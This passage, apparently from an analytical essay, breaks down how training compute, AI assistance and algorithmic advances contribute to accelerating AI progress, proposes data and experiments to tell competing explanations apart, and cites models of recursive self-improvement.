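### Progress and its acceleration

METR's 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration, so it can't be compared directly with compute's share of progress in other studies. Suppose a company used to make 100 units of progress a year, 60 from training compute and 40 from algorithms, and now makes 200. If growth in training compute did not change, METR's guess implies:

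| Source | Units before | Units added | Units now | Share of current progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30% |
| AI assistance | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40% |
| Other algorithmic progress | 40 | 20 | 60 | 30% |

Training compute does not contribute to the acceleration, but it still accounts for 30 per cent of current progress. Under Tadepalli's split, AI assistance would account for 22 per cent of current progress instead of 40 per cent, and the additional research compute would account for 18 per cent. If progress had become only 1.4 times as fast, AI assistance would account for 23 per cent of current progress even under METR's split.

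AI assistance also uses chips, so counting it only as labour understates the computing power that goes into research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work used about 12 per cent of the company's research and development compute in one week of July.

### Data that would separate the explanations

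The most useful data would be a quarterly record of Anthropic's compute since 2024, divided among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and AI agents. A jump in experimental compute above its earlier trend would support Tadepalli's explanation, while a jump in reinforcement learning compute would support nostalgebraist's. If neither happened, METR's explanation would look much stronger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how compute is allocated and how much research AI does, but a one-week snapshot can't show what changed in late 2025.

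Anthropic could also train a model with its methods from before October 2025 and its current amount of reinforcement learning. If that model came close to the newest ones, more reinforcement learning would explain most of the gain, and if it fell far short, newer methods would explain most of it.

Records of when researchers had each idea and when the company used it would also help. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests that a jump in OpenAI's pre-training results around March 2026 came from two years of delayed research being added to one model at once, followed by larger runs on spare compute. A company that saved up ideas like this would seem to speed up even if its researchers had not become more productive.

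A company could measure substitution directly by giving similar research teams the same AI tools but different compute budgets. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a general case for experiments because experts disagree widely about whether a lack of compute would stop AI from rapidly improving its own software.

Forecasts of that kind of self-improvement depend heavily on how fast algorithms become more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research with fixed compute and human labour and finds that AI capabilities are probably improving fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, but that efficiency progress is "on the knife-edge". Acceleration sustains itself in 49 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in that result.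 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the most important unknowns that companies could help to measure, along with how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI makes.
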